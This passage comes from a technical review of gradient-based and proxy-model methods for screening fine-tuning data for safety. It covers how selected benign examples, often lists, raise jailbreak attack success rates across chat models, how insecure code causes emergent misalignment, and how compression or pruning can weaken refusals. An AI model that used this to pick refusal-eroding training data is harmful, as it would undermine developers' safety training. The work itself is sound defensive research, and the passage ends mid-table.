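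None of the Pythia models was clearly better than random selection at choosing data for Llama-2-7B, which scores 56.2 when it selects its own data. Xia and colleagues suggest that transfer is unpredictable when models differ greatly in ability. But Pythia and Llama 2 also have different tokenizers and pre-training data, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference matters.

An even older and weaker model can select data for Llama 2 when the score doesn't depend on a reference set. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, attached five LoRA adapters to GPT-2 and trained them on Alpaca. If G₁ and G₂ are the average lengths of an example's gradient at an early and a later epoch, and V is the variance of the later lengths across the five adapters, the score is approximately

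(G₁ − G₂) / (G₁V)

The score is high when the gradient shrinks during training and its length varies little across the adapters. For example, a gradient whose length shrinks from 10 to 6 scores 0.2 if the variance is 2 and 0.1 if it is 4. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B on the highest-scoring 5% to 15% of two versions of Alpaca. In 19 of 24 comparisons judged by language models, the results matched or beat those of random selection and Superfiltering, an earlier method that also uses GPT-2.

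This method measures whether an example is learnable, and learnability may be similar across many models. GPT-2 has no safety training, so its success here is only weak evidence that it could compute a useful safety score.

### Harmful examples chosen with one model and used on others

The most direct safety evidence comes from He and colleagues, who selected 100 Alpaca examples with Llama-2-7B-Chat and also fine-tuned three other chat models on them. The table gives the ASR in per cent, with the standard deviation over five runs in brackets.

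| Fine-tuned model | 100 random examples | 100 selected with Llama-2-7B-Chat | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 13.0 (8.6) | 66.5 (5.5) | 53.5 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 28.8 (8.5) | 61.8 (4.0) | 33.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Chat | 25.9 (3.4) | 43.3 (11.3) | 17.4 |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 34.2 (8.0) | 48.8 (7.5) | 14.6 |

The selected examples were more harmful than random ones in every model. With five runs per group, each increase is about three standard errors or more, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The increase was largest in the model that computed the scores and smallest in Gemma, which Google developed separately. But He and colleagues also trained Gemma with a lower learning rate, which may account for part of the difference.

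On Dolly, the selected examples raised the ASR of Llama-2-13B-Chat to 64.3%, compared with 19.7% for random examples. This was higher than the 53.3% they caused in Llama-2-7B-Chat.

These results show that the harmful effect transfers, but not that the models would rank the examples alike. He and colleagues didn't score Alpaca with the other three models, so they couldn't compare the rankings. The effect could transfer even if the rankings differed. Suppose Alpaca contains 5,000 lists, every list weakens every model equally, and each model gives lists its highest scores but orders them at random. Two models' top 100 would share only about two examples on average, yet either set would do the same damage to both models.

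List formatting probably explains part of the transfer. Of the 100 examples the gradient method selected from Alpaca, 45 asked for a list. He et al. also picked 100 list examples using keywords in the instructions, without gradients, and these raised the ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat to 39.4%. A similar set of mathematics examples raised it to 56.3%. Their activation-based method, whose top choices from Alpaca were all lists, transferred at least as well as the gradient method. It gave an ASR of 71.8% on Llama-2-13B-Chat, 57.0% on Llama-3-8B-Chat and 49.3% on Gemma.

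A developer who wants to remove dangerous data can benefit if the effect transfers, even if the models' rankings disagree. But the experiment covers only the 100 highest-scoring examples, and the developer also needs the remaining data to be safe for the target model. The proxy had seven billion parameters and the targets had between seven and 13 billion, so the experiment also doesn't test a much smaller proxy, which could save the most compute.

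### Smaller models and insecure code

Reddy and colleagues tested much smaller models on emergent misalignment, where training on insecure code leads to harmful behaviour in other contexts. They used five sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder to repeat their test of separating insecure from secure code. The harmful reference answers came from models trained on the insecure code, but none of the five scoring models had been trained on it.

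| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.507 |
| 3 billion | 0.549 |
| 7 billion | 0.573 |
| 14 billion | 0.590 |
| 32 billion | 0.552 |

With 6,000 examples of each kind, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.005, so the smallest model's score is indistinguishable from chance, while the others are slightly but clearly above it. Reddy and colleagues conclude that small or medium-sized models may sometimes give a sharper signal than the largest one. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models did so here, but the smallest model, which would save the most computation, gave no usable signal.

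The drop at 32 billion parameters may have a technical cause. The method uses gradients from only the last four blocks, which are four of 24 in the smallest model and four of 64 in the largest. The models therefore differ in how much of each the score covers, as well as in size.

Even the scores with the best of these AUCs would make a poor filter. If the scores of secure and insecure examples follow normal distributions with equal spread, and a developer removes the highest-scoring 20% of an equal mixture, a filter with an AUC of 0.590 removes about 24% of the insecure examples and 16% of the secure ones. The Mistral model had an AUC of 0.865 after training on insecure code, and a filter with that AUC removes about 37% of the insecure examples and 3% of the secure ones.

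### Tests across model families

Reddy and colleagues also tested whether the signal transfers between Mistral-Small-24B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They kept the same scoring model but replaced its reference answers with harmful answers from the other model family.

| Scoring model | AUC with Mistral's harmful answers | AUC with Qwen's harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, after training on insecure code | 0.865 | 0.832 |
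| Qwen, after training on insecure code | 0.247 | 0.604 |
| Mistral, before | 0.431 | 0.502 |
| Qwen, before | 0.535 | 0.552 |

After training on insecure code, Mistral separated the examples almost as well with Qwen's answers as with its own. Qwen's AUC fell from 0.604 with its own answers to 0.247 with Mistral's. An AUC of 0.247 means the ranking is inverted, so a filter based on it would mostly remove secure code. Reversing the ranking would give an AUC of 0.753, better than Qwen achieved with its own answers, but someone screening data without labels wouldn't know to reverse it.

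Each column of the table also shows the effect of using one model to score in place of the other. With Qwen's harmful answers as the reference, Mistral, the smaller model, was a better scorer than Qwen (0.832 against 0.604). With Mistral's answers as the reference, Qwen was a far worse scorer than Mistral. Whether a proxy works can therefore depend on which model replaces which.

The inversion may come partly from the form of the score, which uses harmful references without safe counterparts. He and colleagues' one-sided ranking of Dolly was also inverted, even though the same model did the scoring and the training. Subtracting the similarity to safe answers corrected it. Reddy and colleagues didn't try this subtraction with insecure code, so the difference between model families may be smaller than the low AUC implies.

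Before training on insecure code, both models were also close to chance with the other family's answers. A developer could first fine-tune a small proxy on known insecure code, which would take relatively little compute. But this would help only if the proxy became misaligned in the same way as the target.

### Transfer after retraining

Two later studies tested transferred rankings by training models on data changed according to those rankings. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) examines emergent misalignment caused by three datasets of wrong advice. For each pair of models, one model ranked the examples by influence, and the other was trained in separate runs without the most influential 20% and without the least influential 20%. A larger difference between the two results meant that the ranking worked better.

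The rankings transferred across model families, but scores from the target model generally worked best. Within the Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families, transfer between two models could be stronger in one direction than the other, and a larger scoring model wasn't consistently better. These results agree with Reddy and colleagues' findings about direction and size, but are more encouraging about transfer between families.

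*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) used influence rankings to choose training examples to rewrite instead of remove. Rankings from OLMo2-1B remained useful for much larger models and for models from other families. They made the effect of rewriting weaker in some cases and stronger in others than the target model's own ranking did, depending on the target, the stage of training, and whether the examples came from the top or the bottom of the ranking.

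### Whether indirect harms transfer less well

Reddy and colleagues had found in their mathematics test that using a smaller scoring model reduced quality too much. Even so, they used Qwen 3 0.6B to build SafeTulu, their filtered version of Tulu 3, and report that it improved safety in models from several families. They attribute the contrast with the insecure-code results to the kind of harm involved. Insecure code contains no generally harmful text, so its link to harmful answers on other subjects depends on how a particular model generalizes. Ordinary data may weaken refusals more directly, and in a way that many models share.

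He and colleagues' results fit this explanation. A list that encourages a model to start answering has a fairly direct effect, and it harmed all four models. But two results show that indirect harms can also transfer. Mistral's AUC stayed at 0.832 with Qwen's answers, and rankings of wrong advice worked across model families.

The tests also differ in how easily an inaccurate proxy could pass them. The secure and insecure code examples have very similar formats, so a score that responds mainly to format can't separate them. Tulu 3 mixes conversations, code and mathematics, so a small model could remove harmful data from it by recognizing a risky format, even if it ranked the examples within that format incorrectly. Comparing proxy and target scores on examples of a single format, such as lists, would help show which explanation is right.

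## Can a better proxy be built from the target model itself?

Existing small models may differ from the target in tokenizer, training data and refusal style, and they come only in the sizes their developers released. A proxy made by compressing the target starts without these differences and can be almost any size. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called IProX for building such proxies. IProX first shrinks the target's weight matrices in a way meant to preserve gradient similarities, then briefly trains the smaller model to match the target's gradients and outputs.

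### Why ordinary compression isn't enough

The usual way to shrink an n × m weight matrix W is to replace it with a product UV, where U is n × r and V is r × m. The two factors contain r(n + m) parameters instead of nm. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank r of 1,024 halves the number of parameters, and a rank of 614 removes 70% of them. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits W into directions ordered by strength. Keeping the r strongest gives the rank-r approximation with the smallest sum of squared errors in the weights.

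Small errors in the weights can still cause large errors in the influence scores. Chen and colleagues used ordinary SVD to compress a small four-layer network trained on synthetic data. Mild compression hardly changed the network's loss, but the Spearman correlation between its influence scores and the original's fell much faster. A compressed model can therefore perform its task well but no longer rank examples as the original does.

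### Weighting the errors that matter

IProX changes what the decomposition tries to preserve. As before, let a be a layer's input for a single token and δ its output gradient. If compression changes W by an error matrix E, the loss on an example changes by about

e(z) = δᵀEa

Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the average change in the layer's contribution to the similarity of two examples is at most a constant times the square root of the average of e(z)². They therefore choose the compressed matrix Ŵ, of rank r, that minimizes

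‖C_δ^{1/2} (W − Ŵ) C_a^{1/2}‖²

The squared double bars stand for the sum of the squared entries. C_a and C_δ are the averages of aaᵀ and δδᵀ over a sample of data. These are second-moment matrices, whose diagonal entries are the mean squares of each input and each output gradient. The exponent 1/2 means the matrix square root. This expression equals the average of e(z)² if the layer's inputs are statistically independent of its output gradients, which is a common approximation.

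The solution is to multiply W by the two square roots, keep the r strongest directions of the result, and then undo the multiplication.

For example, suppose W has 3 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the approximation can keep only one direction. Ordinary SVD keeps the first direction because 3 is larger. IProX also takes into account the typical sizes of the inputs and output gradients. If these are 1 for the first input and first output gradient, and 2 for the second input and second output gradient, the weighted entries are 1 × 3 × 1 = 3 and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so IProX keeps the second direction. Its squared error in the weights is 9, compared with 4 for SVD, but its squared weighted error is 9, compared with 64 for SVD.

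The weighting can also make safety screening worse. If the second direction matters mainly for harmful requests, and the sample contains hardly any of them, the typical input and gradient along that direction might both be 0.5. Its weighted entry is then 0.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, and IProX drops it.

Two of the assumptions behind the bound are doubtful here. One limits how much larger the errors can be on the reference examples than on the candidates, but the harmful reference answers are deliberately unlike the candidates. The other requires that Ea, the error in the layer's output, is never nearly perpendicular to δ, but minimizing e(z)² favours such errors. For example, if δ = (1, 0) and Ea = (0, 5), then e(z) is zero even though the layer's output has changed by 5, which could alter the gradients. The bound is a good reason to try the weighting, but it doesn't guarantee accurate scores.

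Computing the square roots directly would be slow, because C_a alone has 16.8 million entries for a layer with 4,096 inputs. Chen and colleagues instead record a and δ for 512 to 2,048 tokens sampled from a small "probe set" of examples, and do most of the computation on matrices whose dimensions don't exceed the number of samples. The probe set is a random 0.1% of the candidate pool, which is about 15 examples for their main pool, Dolly, with its roughly 15,000. Tripling the probe set raised the average benchmark score by 0.3 points, and replacing 30% of it with near-duplicates lowered the score by 1.1 points.

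### Matching the target's gradients and outputs

Errors accumulate from layer to layer, so IProX has a second stage that trains the compressed model on another 0.9% of the pool. Let G be the target's gradient for W. The chain rule, applied as for LoRA adapters, gives the gradients that the two factors should have:

GVᵀ for U, and UᵀG for V

Training reduces the angle between these and the proxy's actual gradients. It compares the small matrices instead of rebuilding a full gradient from the proxy, so scoring remains fast later. The complete objective is

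L_GA + λ L_KL

L_GA is one minus the cosine for each factor, averaged over layers. L_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the proxy's next-token probabilities are from the target's. The constant λ, set to 0.1 in the main experiments, weights the second term. Without this term, the proxy could match gradients while its outputs drift away from the target's.

The second stage compares gradients for batches of four examples, while screening needs the gradient of each example. If the target's gradients for two examples are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the proxy's are (0, 1) and (1, 0), the sums match even though the proxy has swapped the two gradients. The objective doesn't penalize such a swap within a batch, though varying the batches makes an exact swap unlikely to last.

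Even perfect matching wouldn't reproduce full scoring, because the factors' gradients, like an adapter's, omit any part of G that is orthogonal to both factors. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 614, that part contains about 72% of the dimensions.

### Results on ordinary tasks

Chen and colleagues warmed up each target model on a random 5% of Dolly for one epoch and built the proxies from the warmed-up model. They ranked the whole pool by the cosine between each example's gradient and the average gradient of a task's reference examples. They then fine-tuned all the target's weights, except any they had frozen, on the top 5% of the pool. The table gives the average score on MMLU, BBH and TyDiQA, with each proxy's size in brackets.

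| Target model | Selected by the target | Existing smaller model | IProX, 30% removed | IProX, 50% removed | IProX, 70% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.05 | 47.35 (1B) | 48.97 (2.5B) | 47.94 (1.8B) | 47.54 (1.3B) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 45.16 | 44.12 (1B) | 47.06 (3B) | 46.53 (2.3B) | 45.65 (1.6B) |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.69 | 63.81 (1.7B) | 65.32 (3.1B) | 64.42 (2.2B) | 64.18 (1.5B) |
| Qwen2-7B | 61.22 | 59.06 (1.5B) | 61.62 (5.8B) | 60.79 (4.4B) | 60.43 (3.3B) |

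Every IProX proxy selected better data than the existing smaller model, but most of them were also larger. The fairest comparisons are between proxies of similar size, where IProX's advantage was only 0.19 points for Llama, with a somewhat larger proxy, and 0.37 points for Qwen3, with a somewhat smaller one. Xia and colleagues saw results vary by about half a point between training runs in similar experiments of their own, so neither difference is convincing alone. The consistency of the advantage across four model families is better evidence. The pattern also held with influence functions in place of plain gradient similarity, and with two other candidate pools.

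Most of the differences come from TyDiQA, whose reference set has only nine examples. For Llama, the TyDiQA scores ranged from 38.84 to 43.10, while the MMLU scores were within a point of each other. The comparison also has no random-selection baseline, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit of gradient scoring each proxy kept.

In three of the four families, at least one proxy selected better data than the target did. That is good for data selection, but it means these proxies rank examples differently from their targets, since a proxy with the same ranking would only have matched the target's result. The difference may be large, because Chen and colleagues report rank correlations only for the small synthetic network, not for any language model.

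Removing parts of the method shows which of them matter. The table gives average scores for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Version | 2.5B proxy | 1.8B proxy | 1.3B proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete IProX | 48.97 | 47.94 | 47.54 |
| Second stage without matching output probabilities | 48.75 | 47.61 | 46.85 |
| No second stage | 48.08 | 46.51 | 45.93 |
| Ordinary SVD, then the second stage | 46.63 | 45.64 | 44.94 |

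With ordinary SVD, even the 2.5B proxy did worse than the existing 1B model, which scored 47.35. Without the second stage, the two smaller proxies also did worse than the 1B model. Compressing the target is therefore not always better than using an existing model, and both the weighting and the extra training contribute to the result.

### Time saved and limits on size

On one GH200 processor, scoring took about 90 minutes with the target 3B Llama model and about 40 minutes with the existing 1B model. With IProX, scoring took 38 to 44 minutes. Its first stage added about 2 minutes and its second added 3 to 5, for a total of 43 to 51 minutes. IProX was therefore about twice as fast as the 3B model and slightly slower than the 1B model.

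These times may not carry over to other settings. The 2.5B proxy has more than 80% of the target's parameters, so one would expect it to take about 75 minutes instead of at most 44. Chen and colleagues also searched over three learning rates and four values of λ for the second stage. If the 3 to 5 minutes cover a single run, trying all 12 combinations would take 36 to 60 minutes and cancel most or all of the saving. A developer could avoid this by reusing settings or screening a much larger dataset, where the search takes a small part of the total time.

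The method can't shrink a model indefinitely. The embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, and the output layer tolerate compression poorly, so IProX leaves them at full size. This is partly why removing 70% of the weights elsewhere still leaves 3.3 billion of Qwen2-7B's parameters. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier findings that models become much worse when compression leaves less than about a tenth of the original rank. With 90% of the weights removed, their Llama proxy scored 46.67, below the existing 1B model, but the Qwen2-7B proxy scored 59.64, still above the existing 1.5B model.

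### Removing whole layers

A simpler way to build a proxy is to delete the blocks that seem to contribute least. *ShortGPT* (2024) scores each block as one minus the average cosine similarity between its input and output vectors. A block that turns (1, 0) into (1, 0.1) scores 0.005, while one that turns it into (1, 1) scores 0.29, so the first is a better candidate for deletion. The score needs only forward passes, but it measures how much a block changes the activations, not how much it affects gradients. Even a small change along the direction that triggers refusal could be important.

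Chen and colleagues kept the top 70% of blocks and used the shortened models as proxies. These gave average scores of 46.16 for Llama, 45.00 for Gemma, 63.63 for Qwen3 and 58.03 for Qwen2. Only the shortened Gemma beat the existing smaller model. The shortened models had no second stage, but IProX without its second stage still scored 48.08 on Llama, about two points higher than the shortened model.

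### Training a small model to predict the scores

A screener can also compute influence scores for a sample of examples and train a small model to predict the other examples' scores from their text. Each prediction takes only a forward pass through the small model.

*MATES* (Yu, Das and Xiong, 2024) uses this approach to choose pre-training text. For each example, they take one training step from the same starting model and measure how much the loss on a reference task falls. This includes effects that a gradient inner product misses because it is only a first-order approximation. They then train BERT-base, a small language model, to predict the measured effect, and update it every 10,000 training steps.

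When Yu and colleagues kept the predictor up to date, the Spearman correlation between predicted and measured effects rose to about 0.7. Predictors trained at only one checkpoint stayed below 0.5. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, a filter that removes the top 20% of examples by predicted score would remove about 58% of the examples that exact scoring would remove at a correlation of 0.7, and about 44% at 0.5. Data chosen with the updated predictor raised the average accuracy of a one-billion-parameter model to 47.5, from 46.4 with random data.

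Measuring the labels takes the most computation. Yu and colleagues measured 160,000 effects for this model at about 2.5 seconds each, which takes 14 hours on eight processors. Selection took 11.5% of the total computation, which is modest for a long pre-training run. But someone screening a dataset of 200,000 examples would save little by measuring 160,000 of them.

Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür (2025), in *Neural Networks for Learnable and Scalable Influence Estimation of Instruction Fine-Tuning Data*, apply the idea to instruction data with much smaller networks. Their slides, *Cheap Neural Networks for Learnable and Scalable Influence Estimation of Instruction Fine-Tuning*, describe networks 0.0027% as large as a language model, or about 190,000 parameters for a seven-billion-parameter model. The networks train on 5% of the data and reduce the time by 77% to 99%. Their mean squared error is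 0.067, or a typical error of 0.26. Whether that is small depends on how widely the true values vary, but an error of that size would obscure the differences of a few hundredths between the cosines that He and colleagues measured.

Chen and colleagues also tried a predictor, and it did worse than the existing smaller model in every family except Gemma. But they trained only its final layer, on about 150 labelled examples, so this was a weak version of the method. Rare dangerous examples are also a problem, as they are with randomly chosen landmarks. If one example in 1,000 weakens refusals, a random sample of 150 has an 86% chance of containing none. A compressed proxy avoids this problem because it computes a gradient for every candidate.

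### Does a compressed model still refuse?

Chen and colleagues tested IProX only on knowledge, reasoning and question answering. If compression makes a proxy comply with harmful requests, the proxy could be as poor a guide to the target's refusals as a small model with little safety training.

*Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025) explains how low-rank compression could weaken refusal. Earlier work found that chat models refuse when their activations contain a particular direction. A compressed layer can only output combinations of the directions it kept. If the refusal direction is 0.8 times a kept direction plus 0.6 times a dropped one, compression removes 0.6² = 36% of the refusal direction's squared length. The argument doesn't establish how much of the refusal direction compression drops in a real model, and other layers might make up for the loss.

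Experiments by Asante and colleagues give some indirect support. They put personal details in a conversation with Llama-2-13B, showed the model examples of refusing to reveal such details, and then asked for the details. The original model revealed them 3% of the time, and six compressed versions did so 13% to 29% of the time. But these were base models without safety training, and the experiments didn't test harmful requests. The compressed models may simply have become worse at following the examples.

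Evidence on chat models comes from other kinds of compression. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) compared refusal directions before and after compression. Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits, left the direction almost unchanged, with cosines of at least 0.99. Pruning, which sets weights to zero, moved it much further, with cosines from 0.34 to 0.90 when half the weights were pruned.

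Wanda, one of the pruning methods Chhabra and Khalili used, resembles IProX because it uses a sample of data to decide which weights matter. They ran it once with harmful requests and refusals as the sample and once with ordinary Alpaca data. The table gives the ASR on 100 harmful requests with added text designed to break refusals.

| Model | Original | Pruned using refusals | Pruned using Alpaca |
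|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 9% | 13% | 24% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1% | 4% | 13% |

Without the added text, pruning changed the ASR by at most three percentage points, so a simple test could miss the damage. Using refusal data to choose which weights to prune prevented most of the increase. However, the refusal data and the test requests came from the same collection, so the benefit may be smaller for other harms. Chhabra and Khalili attribute the loss of safety to the shift in the refusal direction, but their figures fit this only partly, because pruning with refusal data moved the direction further than pruning with Alpaca yet left the models safer.

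Refusal can also fail abruptly as compression increases. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a sharp drop in a vision-language model's safety between 30% and 50% pruning, while four-bit quantization preserved refusals better. Pruning the 30 components that had seemed most important for refusal had the same effect as pruning random ones, so leaving a few critical layers uncompressed may not be enough to preserve refusal. *SafeStart* (2026), reviewing recent work, also describes weight quantization as close to neutral for most models. A quantized copy of the target may therefore be a safer proxy than a heavily factorized one, but it mainly saves memory, while IProX also reduces computation.

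None of these experiments used IProX, whose second stage might restore refusals by matching the target's output probabilities. It can do so only if its training data contain requests that the target refuses, and 150 random examples from an ordinary dataset may contain none. A screener could add harmful requests with refusals to both the probe set and the second stage's training data. They could then check whether this worked by comparing the proxy's ASR with the target's before scoring, with and without text designed to break refusals.

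## How much computation and storage remain?

Adapters, skipped layers and proxy models reduce different parts of the resources screening needs, so a developer comparing them needs a common unit. One epoch of fine-tuning the target model on the whole dataset works well, because the developer already has to budget for training.

### Counting operations

A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. A full backward pass takes about four, of which two carry the gradient back to each layer's inputs and two compute the gradient of the layer's weights. Training therefore takes about six. With a LoRA adapter, the frozen weights need no gradients, so the backward pass takes about two operations and the total falls to about four. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that trace a model's behaviour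 to its training data, uses the same counts.

These counts leave out random projection and the attention step that compares tokens with one another. In *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, Yin and Rush (2024) calculate that including attention adds about 12% for Llama-2-7B with inputs of 4,096 tokens.

If c is the number of operations per parameter per token, then

scoring cost in epochs = (c / 6) × (size of scoring model / size of target model) × number of checkpoints

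Here c is 6 for full gradients, 4 for adapter gradients and 2 for a forward pass alone.

For a target model with seven billion parameters and a dataset of 100 million tokens, one epoch of full fine-tuning takes 6 × 7 billion × 100 million, or 4.2 × 10¹⁸, operations. Computing adapter gradients at four checkpoints takes 11.2 × 10¹⁸. A warm-up run like the one in LESS, which passes four times over 5% of the data, adds about 0.6 × 10¹⁸. The total is about 11.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 2.8 epochs of full fine-tuning. If the developer trains only an adapter, each epoch takes four operations per parameter per token instead of six, so the same scoring takes as much computation as 4.2 epochs.

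A proxy with 700 million parameters reduces the computation from 2.8 epochs to 0.28. If it also uses a single checkpoint and no warm-up run, the computation falls to 0.07 epochs.

### Does shorter training repay the cost?

Training on less data takes less time, which can offset the time spent scoring. If the developer keeps a fraction k of the tokens and trains for E epochs, this saves the equivalent of (1 − k)E epochs on the full dataset. The table shows how long the planned training must be for the time saved to match the time spent scoring.

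| Scoring with adapter gradients | Cost in epochs | Break-even if 5% is kept | Break-even if 80% is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model, four checkpoints and warm-up | 2.8 | 2.9 epochs | 14 epochs |
| Target model, one checkpoint | 0.67 | 0.7 epochs | 3.3 epochs |
| Proxy a tenth of the size, four checkpoints and warm-up | 0.28 | 0.3 epochs | 1.4 epochs |
| Proxy a tenth of the size, one checkpoint | 0.07 | 0.07 epochs | 0.3 epochs |

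Selecting 5% of the data can therefore save enough training compute to offset even compute-intensive scoring within three epochs. A safety filter that keeps 80% would need 14 epochs, far more than developers normally use for fine-tuning. With a small proxy model for scoring, the filter can offset its compute in an ordinary run, but the amounts of compute are small either way.

The break-even for 5% assumes that the developer would otherwise have trained on all the data. Picking 5% at random, or with a method that takes little compute, would save just as much training. In 2024, Yin and Rush compared selection methods by training more than 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and counting the compute for both selection and training. For a fixed amount of training, the data selected with LESS gave the best results. But for the same total compute, including selection, word matching and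 a small embedding model gave better results on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. LESS outperformed them only when it used a 7-billion-parameter model to select data for a 70-billion-parameter one.

Yin and Rush estimated from curves fitted to these results that the target model must be about ten times as large as the scoring model before gradient-based selection is worthwhile. Reusing the gradients also helped. With Llama-2-7B and the MMLU benchmark, LESS matched the best alternatives when 10 tasks shared the gradient computation and beat them when 20 tasks did.

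A later test by Jiao and colleagues was less favourable to gradients. They selected 10,000 of 200,000 instruction examples and trained Llama-3.1-8B on them for two epochs. Scoring requires 200,000 gradients and training only 20,000, so together they require 11 times as many gradients as training on a random selection. Scoring took about nine hours on one L40S graphics processor and training took 1.5 hours, so the whole process took about seven times as long as training alone. Averaged over three benchmarks, neither LESS nor plain gradient similarity beat random selection. But the scoring model was as large as the target, so this experiment doesn't test the tenfold ratio.

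Neither result establishes whether a safety filter is worthwhile, because its main benefit is a safer model rather than a shorter training run. The results are more useful for estimating how much computation the filter needs. By the operation count, scoring Tulu 3 with the 0.6-billion-parameter model that Reddy and colleagues used takes about 15% of the computation of one training epoch for their 1.7-billion-parameter target and 3% for their 8-billion-parameter one. Removing 20% of the examples could save more computation than the scoring uses.

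Two details reduce the saving. Removing 20% of the examples probably removes less than 20% of the tokens, because in six of Tulu 3's 11 major parts the removed examples were at least 20% shorter than the others. Reddy and colleagues also give only one number of training steps, 2,297, which suggests that they trained for as long on the filtered data as on the full dataset.

### Measured running times

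On one A100, the warm-up run for LESS took 6 hours, computing the gradient features took 48 hours, and comparing and selecting examples took less than a minute. The gradient stage covered about 270,000 examples at four checkpoints, so each example took 0.64 seconds, or 0.16 seconds per checkpoint. If the time grows in proportion to the number of examples, a million examples would take about 200 GPU-hours, including 22 for the warm-up.

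A pass that computes adapter gradients was faster than a pass of adapter training, although by the operation count they should take the same time. The warm-up run processed the equivalent of a fifth of the dataset in 6 hours, so a full epoch at that rate would take 30 hours, while computing gradients at one checkpoint took 12. This explains why Yin and Rush's estimate for LESS, 8.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, is equivalent to only 1.8 epochs. They counted the operations in the warm-up run and used the ratio of running times to estimate the rest.

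Jiao and colleagues also timed the screening itself. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary chat examples and scored the data at one checkpoint on A6000 GPUs. With Llama-3.1-8B, plain gradient similarity took 8 hours and LESS took 9. With Llama-3.2-1B, plain gradient similarity took 1.25 hours, LESS took 2.5, and EK-FAC, which adds an approximate curvature correction, took 12. EK-FAC needed too much memory and computation to run on the 8-billion-parameter model.

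SimpleLoRIF scored far more data in similar GPU time. Reddy and colleagues computed features for all 939,343 Tulu 3 examples in 61 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, or about 8.1 GPU-hours.

The next table converts these figures to GPU time per example at one checkpoint. The last column divides that time by the time the same researchers took to train on one example once.

| Method and data | Scoring model | Processor | Seconds per example | Relative to one training pass |
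|---|---|---|---|---|
| LESS, instruction data | Llama-2-7B | A100 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| Gradient similarity, instruction data | Llama-3.1-8B | L40S | 0.16 | 0.6 |
| Gradient similarity, chat data | Llama-3.1-8B | A6000 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| LESS, chat data | Llama-3.1-8B | A6000 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Gradient similarity, chat data | Llama-3.2-1B | A6000 | 0.45 | 1.6 |
| LESS, chat data | Llama-3.2-1B | A6000 | 0.90 | 3.1 |
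| EK-FAC, chat data | Llama-3.2-1B | A6000 | 4.3 | 15 |
| SimpleLoRIF, Tulu 3 | Qwen 3 0.6B | H100 | 0.031 | Not reported |

Jiao and colleagues repeated the chat test with three sets of unsafe examples. If the hours they report cover all three sets, the A6000 figures should be a third of those shown.

In the table, gradient similarity with the 8-billion-parameter model took about 90 times as long per example as SimpleLoRIF, but this doesn't mean SimpleLoRIF's algorithm is 90 times faster. The larger model needs about 13 times as many operations per token. Computing adapter gradients throughout a model takes four operations per parameter, compared with about 2.6 for gradients of the last four blocks of Qwen 3 0.6B. Together, these two differences account for a factor of about 20. The rest must come from differences in processors, example length and software. An H100 is several times faster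 than an A6000 at this kind of arithmetic.

Software and data can affect running time as much as the method does. Jiao and colleagues tested gradient similarity twice with the same model, and the time per example differed by a factor of 18. Training was also about six times slower in the A6000 test, where they had to train the larger model on one example at a time because memory was limited. A developer can get a more reliable estimate by timing a few hundred examples on their own hardware than by scaling one of these figures.

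Using the 1-billion-parameter Llama as a proxy instead of the 8-billion-parameter one made gradient similarity 6.4 times faster, about as much as the difference in size predicts. LESS became only 3.6 times faster because its extra steps, including projection to 8,192 numbers, took about an hour with either model. With a small proxy, projection can therefore take as long as computing the gradients.

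Small models may also use a processor less efficiently. At 100 million tokens, LESS's gradient stage performed roughly 60 trillion operations per second on an A100. If Reddy and colleagues' 2,297 training steps cover Tulu 3 about once, the dataset has about 600 million tokens. In that case, SimpleLoRIF performed only about 30 trillion operations per second on each H100, which is faster than an A100.

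### Storage for a million examples

Storage is easier to predict than running time because it depends only on the number of examples, checkpoints and entries in each feature. The next table assumes two bytes per entry. Qwen 3 has seven linear layers in each block, so SimpleLoRIF's 64 entries per layer come to 1,792 for the last four blocks.

| Stored for each example | Entries | One checkpoint | Four checkpoints |
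|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model | 7 billion | 14 PB | 56 PB |
| Adapter gradient from LESS, before projection | 135 million | 270 TB | 1,080 TB |
| 32 × 32 matrices, last four blocks of Qwen 3 0.6B | 28,672 | 57 GB | 229 GB |
| Random projection | 8,192 | 16 GB | 66 GB |
| Rank-1 factors, all 28 blocks | 12,544 | 25 GB | 100 GB |
| Rank-1 factors, last four blocks | 1,792 | 3.6 GB | 14 GB |

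An ordinary disk can hold any of the last four. At 10 GB per second, a program can read the 16 GB of projected features in under two seconds. Features this short don't need further compression to save storage, and a developer could use the spare space for longer features or more factors.

Rank-1 factors aren't always smaller than a random projection. Storing them for all 28 blocks takes 25 GB, while an 8,192-dimensional projection takes 16 GB. SimpleLoRIF's small storage therefore comes as much from skipping layers as from factorizing the gradients.

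### What to recompute after a change

Developers often screen more than once, for instance after adding new data or discovering a new kind of harm. The computation needed to repeat the screening depends on what has changed and what the developer has stored.

| Change | Work to repeat |
|---|---|
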